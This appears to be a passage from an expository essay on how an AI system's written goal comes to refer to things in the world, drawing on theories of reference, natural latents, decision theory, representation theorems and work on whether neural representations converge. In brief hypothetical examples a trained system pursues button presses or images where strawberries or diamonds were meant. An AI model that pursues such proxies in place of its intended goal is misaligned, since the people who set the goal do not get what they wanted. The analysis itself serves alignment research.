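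Arbital also suggests having the system describe hypothetical cases, without trying them out, and ask which ones count. Another suggestion is to have it copy the training examples as closely as possible, even buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. These are proposals, not working methods. To pass the test set in Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, a solution must produce a program that could fool its own senses but has learned to pursue the object that causes its sense data.

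Lewis thinks causal theories of reference work often but not always. He prefers to put the causes into a description, so that "beech" might refer, for a given speaker, to the trees that are the causal source of her uses of "beech". The description can then also include facts that aren't about causes, such as what beech leaves look like. Something must still determine what "causal source" refers to, but Lewis can appeal to eligibility for that.

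### What a detector is for

Ruth Millikan uses function to determine which cause counts. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she defines a thing's function as what its ancestors did that explains why it exists. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and have offspring with hearts, so its function is to pump. Accounts of meaning based on function are called teleosemantic.

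The standard example is a frog that snaps at small dark things moving past it, whether they are flies or lead pellets. On Millikan's account, the signal in the frog's brain represents food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught food. The signal is therefore wrong when a pellet triggers it, even though the frog's eye and brain respond as they always do.

Engineers can select detectors much as natural selection selects traits. If they tried many detectors and kept one because it led the robot to diamonds, then its function is to respond to diamonds, and it makes an error when a photograph sets it off. The reason for keeping it singles out diamonds among the causes of the training pictures. The lamp and the mine were also causes, but the engineers didn't keep the detector for finding them.

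The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that selection can't distinguish between properties that always occur together. If every small dark moving thing in the ancestral pond was a fly, a frog that snapped at flies and a frog that snapped at small dark moving things did equally well. Similarly, a detector for diamonds and one for diaglass would have passed the same tests.

Elliott Sober's distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" provides a reply. He described a toy in which balls fall through a series of holes, and only the smallest reach the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size, because colour doesn't affect whether they get through. Likewise, the stones set off the detector because of how diamond refracts light, and whether the robot had examined them made no difference.

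The reply doesn't help with the strawberries, because there the button presses did make a difference: training kept whatever led to presses, including presses for plastic fruit. A defender of the functional account can appeal to the builders' reason for installing the button, which was to get strawberries. But then the builders' intentions supply the referent, and those intentions also need an interpretation. A system that learned to pursue button presses would count as a malfunctioning strawberry-fetcher, even though its choices still ranked worlds by presses.

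### Translating one agent's variable into another's

A camera, a weighing scale and a scratch test measure a stone in different ways, but all their results depend on the stone. This suggests looking for a variable that explains why separate observations agree. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove conditions under which such a variable must be recoverable from another agent's model, even if that agent divides up the world differently (*Natural Latents*).

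They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two observable variables, X₁ and X₂. Alice's model has a latent variable Λ, and Bob's has its own latent variable, Λ′. A latent variable can satisfy two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ)·P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know Λ, neither observable tells us anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either observable alone is enough to work out Λ.

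A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Each agent wants a full explanation of how the observables are connected, so both agents' variables must satisfy mediation. The theorem is that Alice can guarantee that her variable Λ is a function of Bob's variable Λ′, whichever mediating variable he uses, if and only if Λ is a natural latent.

Suppose a shop sells stones in pairs of boxes. Both boxes in a pair hold diamonds or both hold glass, and each box has a red or blue tag chosen by a coin toss. X₁ is the material and tag of the first box, and X₂ is the material and tag of the second. Alice's latent variable is the material. It satisfies redundancy because opening either box reveals it, and mediation because nothing else connects the boxes. Bob has no variable for the material. He thinks in terms of three suppliers, each of which sells only one kind of stone.

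| Bob's variable | Probability | Contents of both boxes | Alice's variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| supplier A | 30% | diamonds | diamond |
| supplier B | 20% | diamonds | diamond |
| supplier C | 50% | glass | glass |

Alice's variable is a function of Bob's, so Bob can evaluate the goal "buy as many boxes of diamonds as possible" by counting the boxes from suppliers A and B. But no one can tell from the boxes whether A or B supplied them, so Bob's variable is not redundant, and Alice's model can't express the goal of buying only from B.

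Bob's variable has to determine Alice's. If it didn't, some value of Bob's variable would allow either diamonds or glass. Given that value, there would be some chance that the first box holds diamonds and some chance that the second holds glass. Mediation makes the boxes independent given that value, so there would also be some chance of a mixed pair, which never occurs.

The "only if" half of the theorem follows from two variables that Bob could have chosen. He could have used X₁ itself, because once he knows everything about the first box, the first box provides no further information about the second. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. He could also have used X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

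*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* distinguishes this version of the underlying result from an older one for latent variables with some randomness. The 2025 version still tolerates small failures of its conditions, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. The majority side is almost redundant, because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem implies that someone who knew the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, well below this limit.

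Natural latents don't always exist. If one pair of boxes in ten held diamonds in one box and glass in the other, no variable would meet both conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting cases to be approximate. Their main example is temperature. We can estimate it from any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium, and once we know it, the detailed states of chunks far enough apart are nearly independent. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises the work on natural latents for its list of examples and for not connecting the mathematics to them rigorously enough.

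Whether the theorem helps with a goal also depends on the choice of observables. If X₁ and X₂ are two pictures from the same camera, the natural latent is the image they share, and five photographs of diamonds may give the same value as five diamonds. If they are two button presses by User2, the natural latent may be User2's opinion. A scratch test on one stone and a density measurement on another from the same batch would be better observables. Somebody has to choose those tests, so part of the binding happens before the theorem applies. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate must still find out which words refer to which natural latents.

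The redundancy condition also excludes some of the variables that made the pointers problem hard. The two agents' models must assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, but neither agent has to observe them, so X₁ and X₂ could be the face and voice of a stranger whom neither will meet. But Wentworth also cares whether a smiling face hides misery. If no observable is enough to determine what the stranger feels, the feeling is not a natural latent, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that another agent's model can express it.

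Wentworth and Lorell reply to the general worry about rival interpretations by pointing out that communication works well. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible referents before hearing the word. Natural latents may explain how. A natural latent contains the least information that can explain the connection between the observables, so a mind with limited capacity that predicts one observable from the other will tend to represent it. This argument is intuitive and not part of the theorem, and whether separately trained systems do converge has to be measured.

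### When the word has no referent

A claim about ghosts can pass part of the test. Suppose the attic door and the cellar door each slam on exactly the nights when the wind blows. One man says the slamming happens because the ghosts are restless, and his neighbour says it happens because of the wind. If the two explanations predict the slamming equally well, then "the ghosts are restless" and "the wind is blowing" are both natural latents, and each translates into the other. But the man wants the ghosts to be happy, and he can't tell from the doors whether they are. A helper that relied on the translation would fit draught excluders, which would stop the noise without giving him what he values.

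Theories of reference disagree about what his word "ghost" refers to. On Lewis's account, a description can refer to something that nearly fits it if nothing fits better, as "Jack the Ripper" could refer to someone who did most of what a detective supposed. Nothing comes close to being a dead person who walks through walls, so "ghost" refers to nothing actual, but we can still tell from the description what a ghost would be like. The goal could therefore rank histories with happy ghosts above histories with miserable ones. Kripke argued that if the unicorn legend has no connection with any real species, then no possible animal would be a unicorn, because nothing determines which of the many possible one-horned species the word refers to. If the same is true of ghosts, the goal doesn't rank even these imaginary histories.

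Wentworth concedes that the pointers problem has no solution for ghosts, or for other latent variables that correspond to nothing. Those who think the world fixes reference can accept this, because a theory that found a referent for every word would be wrong about "ghost". The missing referent may also have little effect on the rest of a person's values. If a man's utility is his family's welfare plus the happiness of ghosts, and the second term is 0 in every history he could bring about, then his family's welfare determines the ranking. But if his only reason to tend his parents' graves is the happiness of their ghosts, the same calculation makes him indifferent to whether anyone tends the graves.

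## Starting from preferences instead of expressions

A man who tends his parents' graves for the sake of their ghosts would rather see the graves tidy than overgrown, whatever "ghost" refers to. If we start from preferences like his, we no longer have to explain how a string of words comes to rank outcomes. His preferences already rank them, and the goal he would state, "keep the ghosts happy", is an incomplete summary of that ranking.

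Planning systems search for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. Wellman and Doyle proposed that, in these systems, an agent's preferences among outcomes are fundamental and its goals are an approximation that makes planning easier to compute.

### Other things being equal

Wellman and Doyle say that a proposition is a goal if the agent prefers it to its opposite, other things being equal. They reject a cruder definition, in which the agent prefers every outcome that meets the goal to every outcome that doesn't. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey may get them in a minute or after a long wait, and may slip on a peel along the way, so many outcomes with bananas are worse for it than many outcomes without them.

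Someone has to specify what the other things are, and a framing does this. It describes each outcome by a list of attributes and never gives two outcomes the same description. In symbols, it is a one-to-one function

φ : Ω → A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

where each Aᵢ is the set of values that one attribute can take. A framing is exact if every combination of values describes some outcome.

Take a framing in which one attribute records whether a proposition γ holds, and let b stand for the values of the other attributes. Then γ is a goal in that framing if the agent likes (γ, b) at least as much as (¬γ, b) for every b where both outcomes exist. It is a strict goal if the agent also likes (γ, b) more for at least one such b. The requirement that both outcomes exist can affect whether γ is a goal.

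### The raincoat

Wellman and Doyle illustrate this with three propositions: p is "I am wearing a raincoat", q is "I am out in the rain", and r is "My dog has no fleas". Other things being equal, the speaker prefers his dog to have no fleas and himself not to be out in the rain. He prefers wearing the coat in the rain and not wearing it otherwise. The utilities below fit these preferences if we also add 1 whenever the dog has no fleas.

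| Situation | Utility | p | p and not q | neither p nor q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coat, in the rain | 5 | yes | no | no |
| no coat, in the rain | 0 | no | no | no |
| coat, out of the rain | 8 | yes | yes | no |
| no coat, out of the rain | 10 | no | no | yes |

The natural framing has the attributes p, q and r. The coat is better in the rain (5 with it, 0 without) but worse out of the rain (8 with it, 10 without), so neither p nor ¬p is a goal. Being out of the rain is a goal because it is better both with the coat (8 to 5) and without it (10 to 0). Having a dog without fleas is also a goal.

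Suppose we replace q with the last two columns of the table, so that the attributes are p, r, "p and not q" and "neither p nor q". These attributes still give every outcome its own description. To test p, we need pairs of outcomes that differ on p and agree on every other attribute. The two rainy rows form such a pair, and he prefers the one with the coat. The third row has no partner, because in its partner he would have to be wearing no coat and also wearing one out of the rain. The fourth row has no partner for a similar reason. Since he prefers the coat in the only possible comparison, "I am wearing a raincoat" is a strict goal.

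A third framing gives the opposite answer, although the speaker's preferences are the same in all three. If the attributes are p, r, "p and q" and "q but not p", only the outcomes out of the rain have partners, and "I am not wearing a raincoat" is a strict goal.

Proposition 2 generalises the example. Suppose there is a framing in which neither γ nor ¬γ is a strict goal. Then either the agent is indifferent about γ in every framing, or γ is a strict goal in one framing and ¬γ is a strict goal in another. Neither of these two framings has to be redundant. A redundant framing has an attribute that its other attributes completely determine.

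Wellman and Doyle also claim too much when they say that a goal in an exact framing is a goal in every framing. If that were true, the goal about fleas would hold in every framing. A counterexample uses the attributes r, q and "my dog has no fleas if and only if I am wearing a raincoat". This framing is exact because every combination of their values describes exactly one outcome. But if we keep the third attribute true while changing r, the coat has to change too. Out of the rain, we then compare wearing a coat and having a dog without fleas, worth 9, with wearing no coat and having a dog with fleas, worth 10, so r is not a goal in this framing.

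The same trick works for any two outcomes where γ holds in one but not the other. A framing can match those two and describe every other outcome so that it has no match. So γ is a goal in every framing only if every outcome with γ is at least as good as every outcome without it, a condition the monkey's bananas didn't meet.

These framings seem perverse, much as "diaglass" is a perverse word, and Lewis's ranking of properties would count against an attribute that combines fleas with raincoats. But this ranking isn't part of the speaker's preferences, so getting from preferences to a goal expression requires a choice of description, just as getting from an expression to preferences requires an interpretation.

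Sometimes a better-worded goal helps. Wellman and Doyle suggest building the qualification into the proposition ("either I am not out in the rain or I am wearing a raincoat"), restricting the goal to rainy outcomes, or finding a deeper goal, such as "I am dry".

Even a good list of goals leaves most of the ranking open. For example, in the natural framing, the goals of staying out of the rain and having a dog without fleas rank two outcomes only if the outcomes match on the coat and one meets every goal that the other meets. The goals therefore rank only 10 of the 28 pairs among the eight outcomes. They don't determine whether it is better to be in the rain with a dog without fleas or indoors with a dog that has them. To rank those outcomes, the designer has to add how strongly the agent prefers each thing, which means specifying more of its utility function.

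### Desirability without worlds

Wellman and Doyle keep the set of outcomes Ω and define preferences on it. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that an agent can do without complete worlds. He argues against a view he calls reductive utility, which has three tenets. The first is that worlds are, more or less, physical configurations of the universe. The second is that a utility function assigns a real number to each world. The third is that this function is computable, meaning a program can calculate its value for any world as accurately as we like.

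The third tenet rules out some very simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can write each history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and a 0 on every other day. Given only zeros, a program that calculated the utility to within 1 would have to print a number near −10 after reading finitely many digits, say the first thousand. It would then print the same number for a history in which the agent presses the button on day 1,001, where the utility is 10. No program can compute this utility function, even though we can state it in one sentence of ordinary English.

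Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their framework, an agent assigns a probability P and a desirability U to propositions. The desirability of a proposition is how good the agent expects things to be if the proposition is true. If A and B cannot both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A)·U(A) + P(B)·U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

A robot might give a probability of 30 per cent to there being five diamonds in a room and 10 per cent to there being two. If the desirabilities are 5 and 2, the desirability of "there are five or two" is their probability-weighted average, (0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 2)/0.4, or 4.25. The desirability of an "or" always lies between those of its parts. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) gives the example of someone who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty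 Museum. She should rank visiting one or the other below definitely visiting the Museum of Jurassic Technology and above definitely visiting the Getty.

On the reductive view, the agent's value for a proposition is an average over the worlds in which it is true. Jeffrey and Bolker require only that the values of propositions satisfy the formula, so, in Demski's words, "we need not assume there are 'worlds' at all." Bolker's axioms also imply that the agent can always make a proposition more specific, so no proposition describes a complete history.

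The button is less of a problem here. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 1/2 to never pressing it, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to 1/3 and the expected utility to about −3.3. After three days, the probability is 1/9 and the expected utility about −7.8. The agent can calculate this without examining an endless string. Since "I press the button now" has a desirability of 10, the agent presses at once.

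Demski later conceded that he had set up a false dichotomy to illustrate several separate points. Since someone can accept a utility function on worlds without requiring it to be computable, the button example counts only against the third tenet. The case against the second depends on whether real agents evaluate worlds or propositions. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions, even approximately, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

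### Propositions in what language?

Vanessa Kosoy's review of Demski's essay raises two objections. One is that the agent's expected utility in the button example can be uncomputable. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random at the beginning of time, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. A computer can simulate this process day by day. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program eventually halts. This is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy, so the agent's expected utility is uncomputable too. Demski's calculation works for his example because he chose convenient probabilities.

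Demski hopes to handle harder cases with logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them, but Kosoy remains unconvinced. Demski acknowledges that where delay brings a real benefit, an agent using this method could put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it will eventually press it.

Her other objection, which matters more for written goals, is that Jeffrey and Bolker's framework doesn't specify what language the propositions belong to or how observations change their desirability. A complete theory would have to specify both. She does agree with Demski that agents should be able to care about human welfare or paperclips without first translating them into quantum fields.

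The averaging formula is one of a representational scheme's rules of combination. It specifies how the value of "five or two diamonds" depends on the values of its parts, but not what makes a proposition in the robot's head about diamonds rather than images of diamonds. If propositions are sets of possible histories, they have definite content, but then the account needs Ω again. If they are sentences in an internal language, they need binding and correspondence like any other string. A defender could treat propositions as basic objects of thought that already have content, but this assumes the content without explaining it.

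Kosoy adds that the framework isn't necessary either, since infra-Bayesian physicalism addresses the problem of ontology while keeping a utility function, though it has the drawback of requiring the monotonicity principle.

### Utilities read off choices

Some economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose, which avoids assuming that there are propositions in the head. On this "revealed preference" view, a robot prefers the left drawer to the right if it would choose the left when it could have either, whether or not it contains a goal expression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports that most philosophers and decision theorists instead regard preferences as judgments that explain choices.

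Representation theorems let us derive numbers from such choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem recovers only utilities, because the probabilities in its gambles are already known. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem recovers the probabilities too. If you would rather win a prize when it rains than win the same prize when it stays dry, you presumably think rain is more likely. Savage showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, calculated from a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to positive affine rescaling.

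These theorems assume far more preferences than anyone could observe. Savage's agent must rank every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world. As Herrmann and colleagues point out, these include an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Bolker objected that it is unreasonable to ask people for preferences about gambles they think cannot occur.

Jeffrey and Bolker's framework lets the agent leave out such gambles, but its preferences then determine less. Here are two robots that rank every proposition in the same order:

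| Proposition | First robot: probability | First robot: desirability | Second robot: probability | Second robot: desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it finds diamonds | 25% | 1 | 37.5% | 2/3 |
| nothing happens | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| it breaks its arm | 25% | −1 | 12.5% | −2 |

One rule converts the first robot's probabilities and desirabilities into the second's: P′ = P·(1 + U/2) and U′ = U/(1 + U/2). The rule also applies to every combination of these propositions and to more specific ones. Since U′ rises whenever U does, the two robots' rankings never differ. For example, both are indifferent between "nothing happens" and "it finds diamonds or breaks its arm". But for the first robot, diamonds are as far above nothing as a broken arm is below it, while for the second, diamonds are only a third as far above nothing as a broken arm is below it, so neither set of desirabilities is a rescaling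 of the other. Herrmann and colleagues note that extra conditions, such as unbounded utility, can restore a unique answer.

An observer also has to decide what the options are. When the robot opens the left drawer, it may be choosing diamonds, the left side of the room, or whatever looks brightest on its camera. Further tests can separate these descriptions only where the descriptions imply different choices. Offering the robot a coin toss between five diamonds in the dark and five photographs reveals nothing about its preference for diamonds if its model cannot represent the first prize.

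Redescribing the options can even remove apparent inconsistencies. A buyer might choose car B over car A because it is faster, C over B because it is safer, and A over C because it is more beautiful. These choices form a cycle, so no utility function on the three cars fits them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome responds to such cases by saying that if the context changes how she sees an option, the option's description should include the context. "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" are then different options, and the cycle disappears. But if we may redescribe options without limit, some utility function will fit any choices, so choices constrain the function only once we have settled which differences between options count.

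### Representation and reality

Even a unique utility function might not describe what an agent wants. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, point out that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes keeps all his preferences among options while his beliefs and desires change to those of his enemy, Moriarty. The theorem uses only Holmes's preferences, so it assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before. But he no longer maximises expected utility relative to his new beliefs and desires.

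Inferring an agent's real desires from the theorem requires a further premise connecting its functions with the agent's mind. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this premise fails whether we treat it as a fact or as a definition. As a claim about how actual people think, it conflicts with the evidence. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although both trips save $10. In experiments, people also regularly violate the axioms of such theorems.

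We could instead define an agent's utilities as whatever numbers the theorem gives. Evidence can't refute a definition, but then we need a reason to think these numbers have anything to do with what people want. An agent with utilities defined this way also can't fail to maximise them, so the advice to maximise expected utility becomes empty.

The definition may still be useful for a robot. If engineers only want to predict which drawer it will open, a function that summarises its choices is enough. But they can't tell from the function whether a variable for diamonds or a variable for images produced those choices, so the function is a poor guide to what the robot will do once they change the lighting.

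Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, starts from probabilities and utilities and derives which preferences an agent ought to have. This fits the everyday idea that we prefer things because of what we want and believe. It also means the agent has utilities for particular outcomes before it has preferences, so preferences can't be what connects those utilities to the outcomes.

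### Building the model around the goal

All these accounts assume that the agent can distinguish outcomes before it ranks them. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, suggest that the goal determines which outcomes the agent distinguishes. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group things under a concept when the things serve the same purpose. To someone who wants to drink, various objects count as cups because they all hold water.

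In their theory, an experience is a finite interaction history, and a goal is a preference relation over probability distributions on experiences. A telic state is a class of distributions that the agent finds equally good. In their example, six routes lead from home to a park. If you only want to reach the park, all six belong to one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass your favourite café form one state and the others form another.

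An agent learns by changing its behaviour to get closer to a telic state it wants. Amir and colleagues measure the distance with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose the desired state contains all the distributions in which you pass the café on 90 per cent of walks. The distance is about 0.53 bits if you now pass it on half of your walks, and about 0.05 bits if you pass it on 80 per cent.

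They allow for an agent that ignores small differences in probability, but this makes it harder to say where one state ends and the next begins. If differences of up to five percentage points don't matter, then 50 per cent is equivalent to 54, and 54 to 58, but 50 is not equivalent to 58. The agent would need another rule, such as fixed bands of probability, to sort every distribution into exactly one state.

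The theory removes one gap in a representational scheme. The agent's states come from the goal, so the goal doesn't have to be bound to a separate variable. However, the agent's preferences concern its own experiences, so they have the usual limits of goals defined on interaction histories. The goal also creates only part of the world-model. For simplicity, Amir and colleagues assume that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment for predicting observations, and the goal determines how the agent groups those predictions. They expect such agents to learn some tasks faster than agents trained on rewards, especially tasks that require visiting several places in order within time limits, but they report no experiment testing this.

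In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo (2026) proposes replacing the ranking with a goal-model, which is the same type of thing as a world-model except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. He describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". A typical utility function gives a number to almost any world but depends on simple features, such as how much people consume. An architect's idea of a great cathedral includes how each part fits with the others, but the architect may have no view on whether a 60 per cent chance of one flawed cathedral is better than a 40 per cent chance of another.

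An agent can pursue such a goal without scoring every possible failure. A rocket aimed at a target corrects its path when it drifts off course, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. Ngo thinks this describes agents best when they are already close to their goals. A student who hopes to run a large company must first choose among very different plans by comparing their chances of success.

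Because a goal-model can use the same variables as the world-model, the agent doesn't have to match a word such as "diamond" to a variable. It still needs a variable that tracks diamonds rather than images of them. The ideal also doesn't determine how to rank outcomes that fall short of it. A cathedral without a spire and one without windows both differ from the architect's plan, and someone must decide which differs more. Ngo calls the idea inchoate, partly because he doesn't know what a world-model is.

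A commenter on Ngo's post compares a utility function or a preference ordering to a table of inputs and outputs, and a goal-model to a program that produces the table. Many programs can produce the same table. For example, two architects might rank every possible cathedral in the same order, one because she cares about how the light falls and the other because he cares about how the music sounds. No one could tell from a record of their preferences among cathedrals which architect cared about light and which cared about music.

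## Do separately trained systems read a goal the same way?

Two AI systems that learned about the world separately may, like the two architects, agree on every familiar case and differ on a new one. They should form similar concepts and give a written goal the same meaning if the world's structure fixes what words refer to, for example through natural latents. But McFadzean's Lemma 1 states that accurate prediction leaves the choice of concepts open. If that is right, systems that predict equally well may interpret the same goal differently.

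### What a capable agent has to know

An agent that can achieve many different goals must have learned to predict its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a precise version of this claim. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The environment's transition function gives the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees the current state, and it can eventually get from any state to any other.

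Goals in this setting are temporal logic formulas. The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals list several of these sub-goals in order, and the number of sub-goals is called the depth. "Or" can join two goals, as when a maintenance robot must repair a machine or find an engineer. A general agent accepts any goal of depth up to n, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.25 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, a general agent succeeds at least 60 per cent of the time.

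The proof uses the agent's choices to work out the probabilities. Suppose a robot will pull a stiff drawer ten times, and we want to know how likely the drawer is to open on each pull. We give the robot a goal it can meet by aiming for either at most r openings or more than r, and we watch which it pursues. If the probability is 0.3, the chance of more than two openings is 62 per cent, but the chance of more than three is only 35 per cent. An ideal robot therefore aims for more than two openings when r is 2, but for at most three when r is 3. An observer who sees it switch at 3 can infer that the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pulls, a switch at 30 narrows the range to between about 0.296 and 0.306.

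Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function from the agent's behaviour alone. An imperfect agent may switch at slightly the wrong point, but the theorem limits the error in the estimate P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If the true transition probability is 0.3, we can estimate it to within about 0.09 from the choices of an agent with δ = 0.5 that handles goals of depth 101. An agent whose goals all concern the next step doesn't need a model of the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that is optimal for all these goals whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices.

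They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The average error in the recovered model was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

Two general agents in the same environment must therefore encode nearly the same transition function. But the theorem can't show that they would read a goal the same way, because its goals are already sets of states, so nobody has to work out which states the word "diamond" refers to. The definition of a general agent also uses the experimenter's reading of each formula to measure success. An agent that mistook the diamond states for the glass states would fail the test however well it predicted transitions, so the theorem assumes agreement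 about what goals mean.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent that saw only part of it would have to learn about latent variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments. It also requires less of the agent, since its proof needs only goals made up of two different sub-goals.

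### When observations fix hidden variables

Even a complete transition function leaves some causal questions open. Suppose each state consists of two variables, X and Y. Richens and colleagues point out that almost any transition function is compatible both with X influencing Y within a time step and with Y influencing X. Two agents could therefore achieve every goal equally well and still disagree about which variable influences the other.

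Researchers in causal representation learning study when data determine the hidden variables behind them. A hidden variable is identifiable if every model of the permitted kind that fits the data recovers it, apart from differences such as the choice of units. Of the two models of a room described earlier, one stores the numbers of diamonds and photographs (n and p) and the other stores their sum and difference (s and d). If both models are permitted and fit the data, n and p are not identifiable, because the second model stores neither as a separate variable.

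Suppose a robot receives two sensor readings, each a weighted sum of n and p with unknown weights, and looks for two independent hidden variables. If n and p are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, then s and d are independent too. The readings fit both pairs equally well, however many the robot collects. One robot could therefore settle on n and another on s, which counts photographs along with diamonds.

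Now suppose that n and p are each either 0 or 5, with equal probability. When s is 0 or 10, d must be 0, and when s is 5, d must be 5 or −5. The sum and difference are therefore dependent, so the robot can reject that pair. The general theorem, which Pierre Comon published in 1994, covers any number of independent hidden variables mixed by an invertible linear map. If at most one of them is normally distributed, the observations determine them all up to their order and scale. The order is unknown and the scale can be negative, so the robot still has to find out which variable stands for diamonds and whether a higher value means more of them.

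Hidden variables in the real world usually influence one another, so a learner can't assume they are independent. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2023) considers hidden variables that affect each other linearly and reach the sensors through a linear mixture. Intervening on each hidden variable in turn is enough to identify the model. If no experiment intervenes on one of the variables, different models fit the data equally well. A robot that can remove the photographs from a room may therefore settle a question that it could never answer by watching. These guarantees require a linear mixture, and the path from a diamond to the pixels of a camera image is not linear.

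### Whether networks form the same concepts

A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called its representation of that input. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and reported convergence even between networks trained on pictures and those trained on text.

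Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the test with 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. The lists of numbers can differ in length between networks, so the researchers compared the relations among inputs. One measure, mutual nearest neighbours, finds the ten images closest to a given image in the vision model and the ten texts closest to the matching text in the language model, then counts how many correspond. Unrelated networks would share about 1 per cent of these neighbours. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities among all the inputs.

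CKA can be high for networks that have nothing in common. Two sets of random numbers score about 0.5 out of 1 when there are as many numbers per input as inputs, and higher when there are more numbers per input. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers to compare, so deeper networks score higher by chance.

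Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the texts so that they no longer matched the images. They recomputed the best match for many shuffles, set the zero point near the top of the resulting scores, and rescaled the real score. Before the correction, CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language models' capability. Afterwards, the correlation fell to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly agreed about which inputs are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore replaced the original claim with a weaker one, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, under which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

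Other researchers dispute what this correction shows. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the overall trend may have vanished because of how the correction treats the best match over layers. If so, global convergence would remain an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between their results is hard to interpret.

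Similarity can also come from shared architecture rather than from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Their average similarity score (CKA) was 0.612 after training, but untrained networks with random settings scored 0.864. The paper attributes much of the similarity to architecture and finds it mainly in the early processing of inputs, not in the later steps that lead to a decision. In contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, though it reports no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

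Whether two representations count as the same depends on which differences we ignore. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the convergence claim until its defenders specify which differences they are ignoring. If we allow any linear transformation and have few inputs, almost any two representations match. For example, a linear map can send 100 linearly independent lists of numbers to any other 100 lists. This is a milder form of the problem Newman found in Russell's theory. If we require distances to match exactly, the representations of networks with different widths generally won't match.

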